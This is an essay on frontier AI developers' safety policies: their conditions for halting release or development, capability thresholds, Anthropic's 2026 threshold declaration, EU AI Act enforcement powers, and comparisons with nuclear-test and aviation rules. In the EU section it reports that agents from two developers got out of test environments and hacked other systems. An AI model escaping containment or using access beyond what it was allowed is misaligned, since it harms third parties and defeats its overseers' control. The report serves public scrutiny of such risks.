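METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both a model's release and its development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting release, and Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development. Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

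The conditions usually require both that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and that the developer lacks adequate safeguards. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" ability, it requires safeguards even during development. Meta has committed to stopping development if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

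Some of these thresholds can be partly measured. OpenAI's "High" level for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Researchers could measure this by comparing novices with and without the model, but the definition does not specify how large a difference is meaningful. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI and Magic rely more on test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a qualitative threshold, but the score may not measure what makes the model dangerous.

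Reaching a threshold has often led to stronger safeguards rather than a halt. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported test results that support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the hacking ability of two models. The public can already use both models, which is consistent with OpenAI's policy if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

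Developers have also loosened their conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly.

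These exceptions resemble the 1992 law that lifts the ban on American nuclear tests if another country conducts one. They reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but a competitor's behaviour is not evidence that a model is safe.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives the policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law makes it harder for a developer to break a promise quietly, but the developer can still change its framework to replace the promise with a weaker one.

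### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had published its estimate of the speed-up five days earlier.

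A condition based on expectations, like a safety buffer, lets a developer act before the danger arrives. The FAA failed to do this after its estimate of 15 crashes. But such a condition is harder for outsiders to check. They can repeat a test on an existing model, but a forecast about future models depends on plans and data that Anthropic keeps private. A less candid company could use the same flexibility to decide that it expected no such danger.

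The declaration appears in a filing, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings. This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate than a voluntary policy does.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without their developers' consent, restrict the models' access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

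Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask for extra safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about large-scale risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An accompanying code of practice asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because developers must describe the next danger before their models reach it.

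The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which may be a serious gap. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a model that causes harm before release, even though it could withdraw a released model that endangers its users.

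### Who can invoke each condition

| Condition | Can outsiders observe it? | Who can invoke it? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard F | No, it depends on classified evidence and judgement | The President, after advice from two secretaries | None |
| Foreign test, under the 1992 law | Usually, except for very small or muffled explosions | Nobody needs to, since the ban lifts by itself | Met in 1998, but no US test followed |
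| Unsafe aircraft | Crashes at once, their causes later | Each country's aviation authority | 737 MAX grounded in 2019 and again, in part, in 2024 |
| Unsafe driverless cars or misleading information | Partly, since the company holds most of the data | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Cruise suspended in 2023 |
| AI developers' thresholds | Partly, through tests of released models | The developer | Stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's declaration in 2026 |
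| Serious risk from an AI model, under EU law | Partly, and the Commission can demand access | The European Commission | Investigations reportedly planned |

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and suspended Cruise's driverless taxis only after people had been hurt, when there was a particular event to point to. AI developers want their conditions for stopping to take effect before anyone is harmed, so they have to rely on test scores and forecasts, which are easier to dispute. The developer also decides whether its own conditions are met, even though it would lose money by stopping. To make the conditions easier to enforce, developers could publish the test, the threshold score and the planned response before training begins, and let an outside evaluator announce the result.
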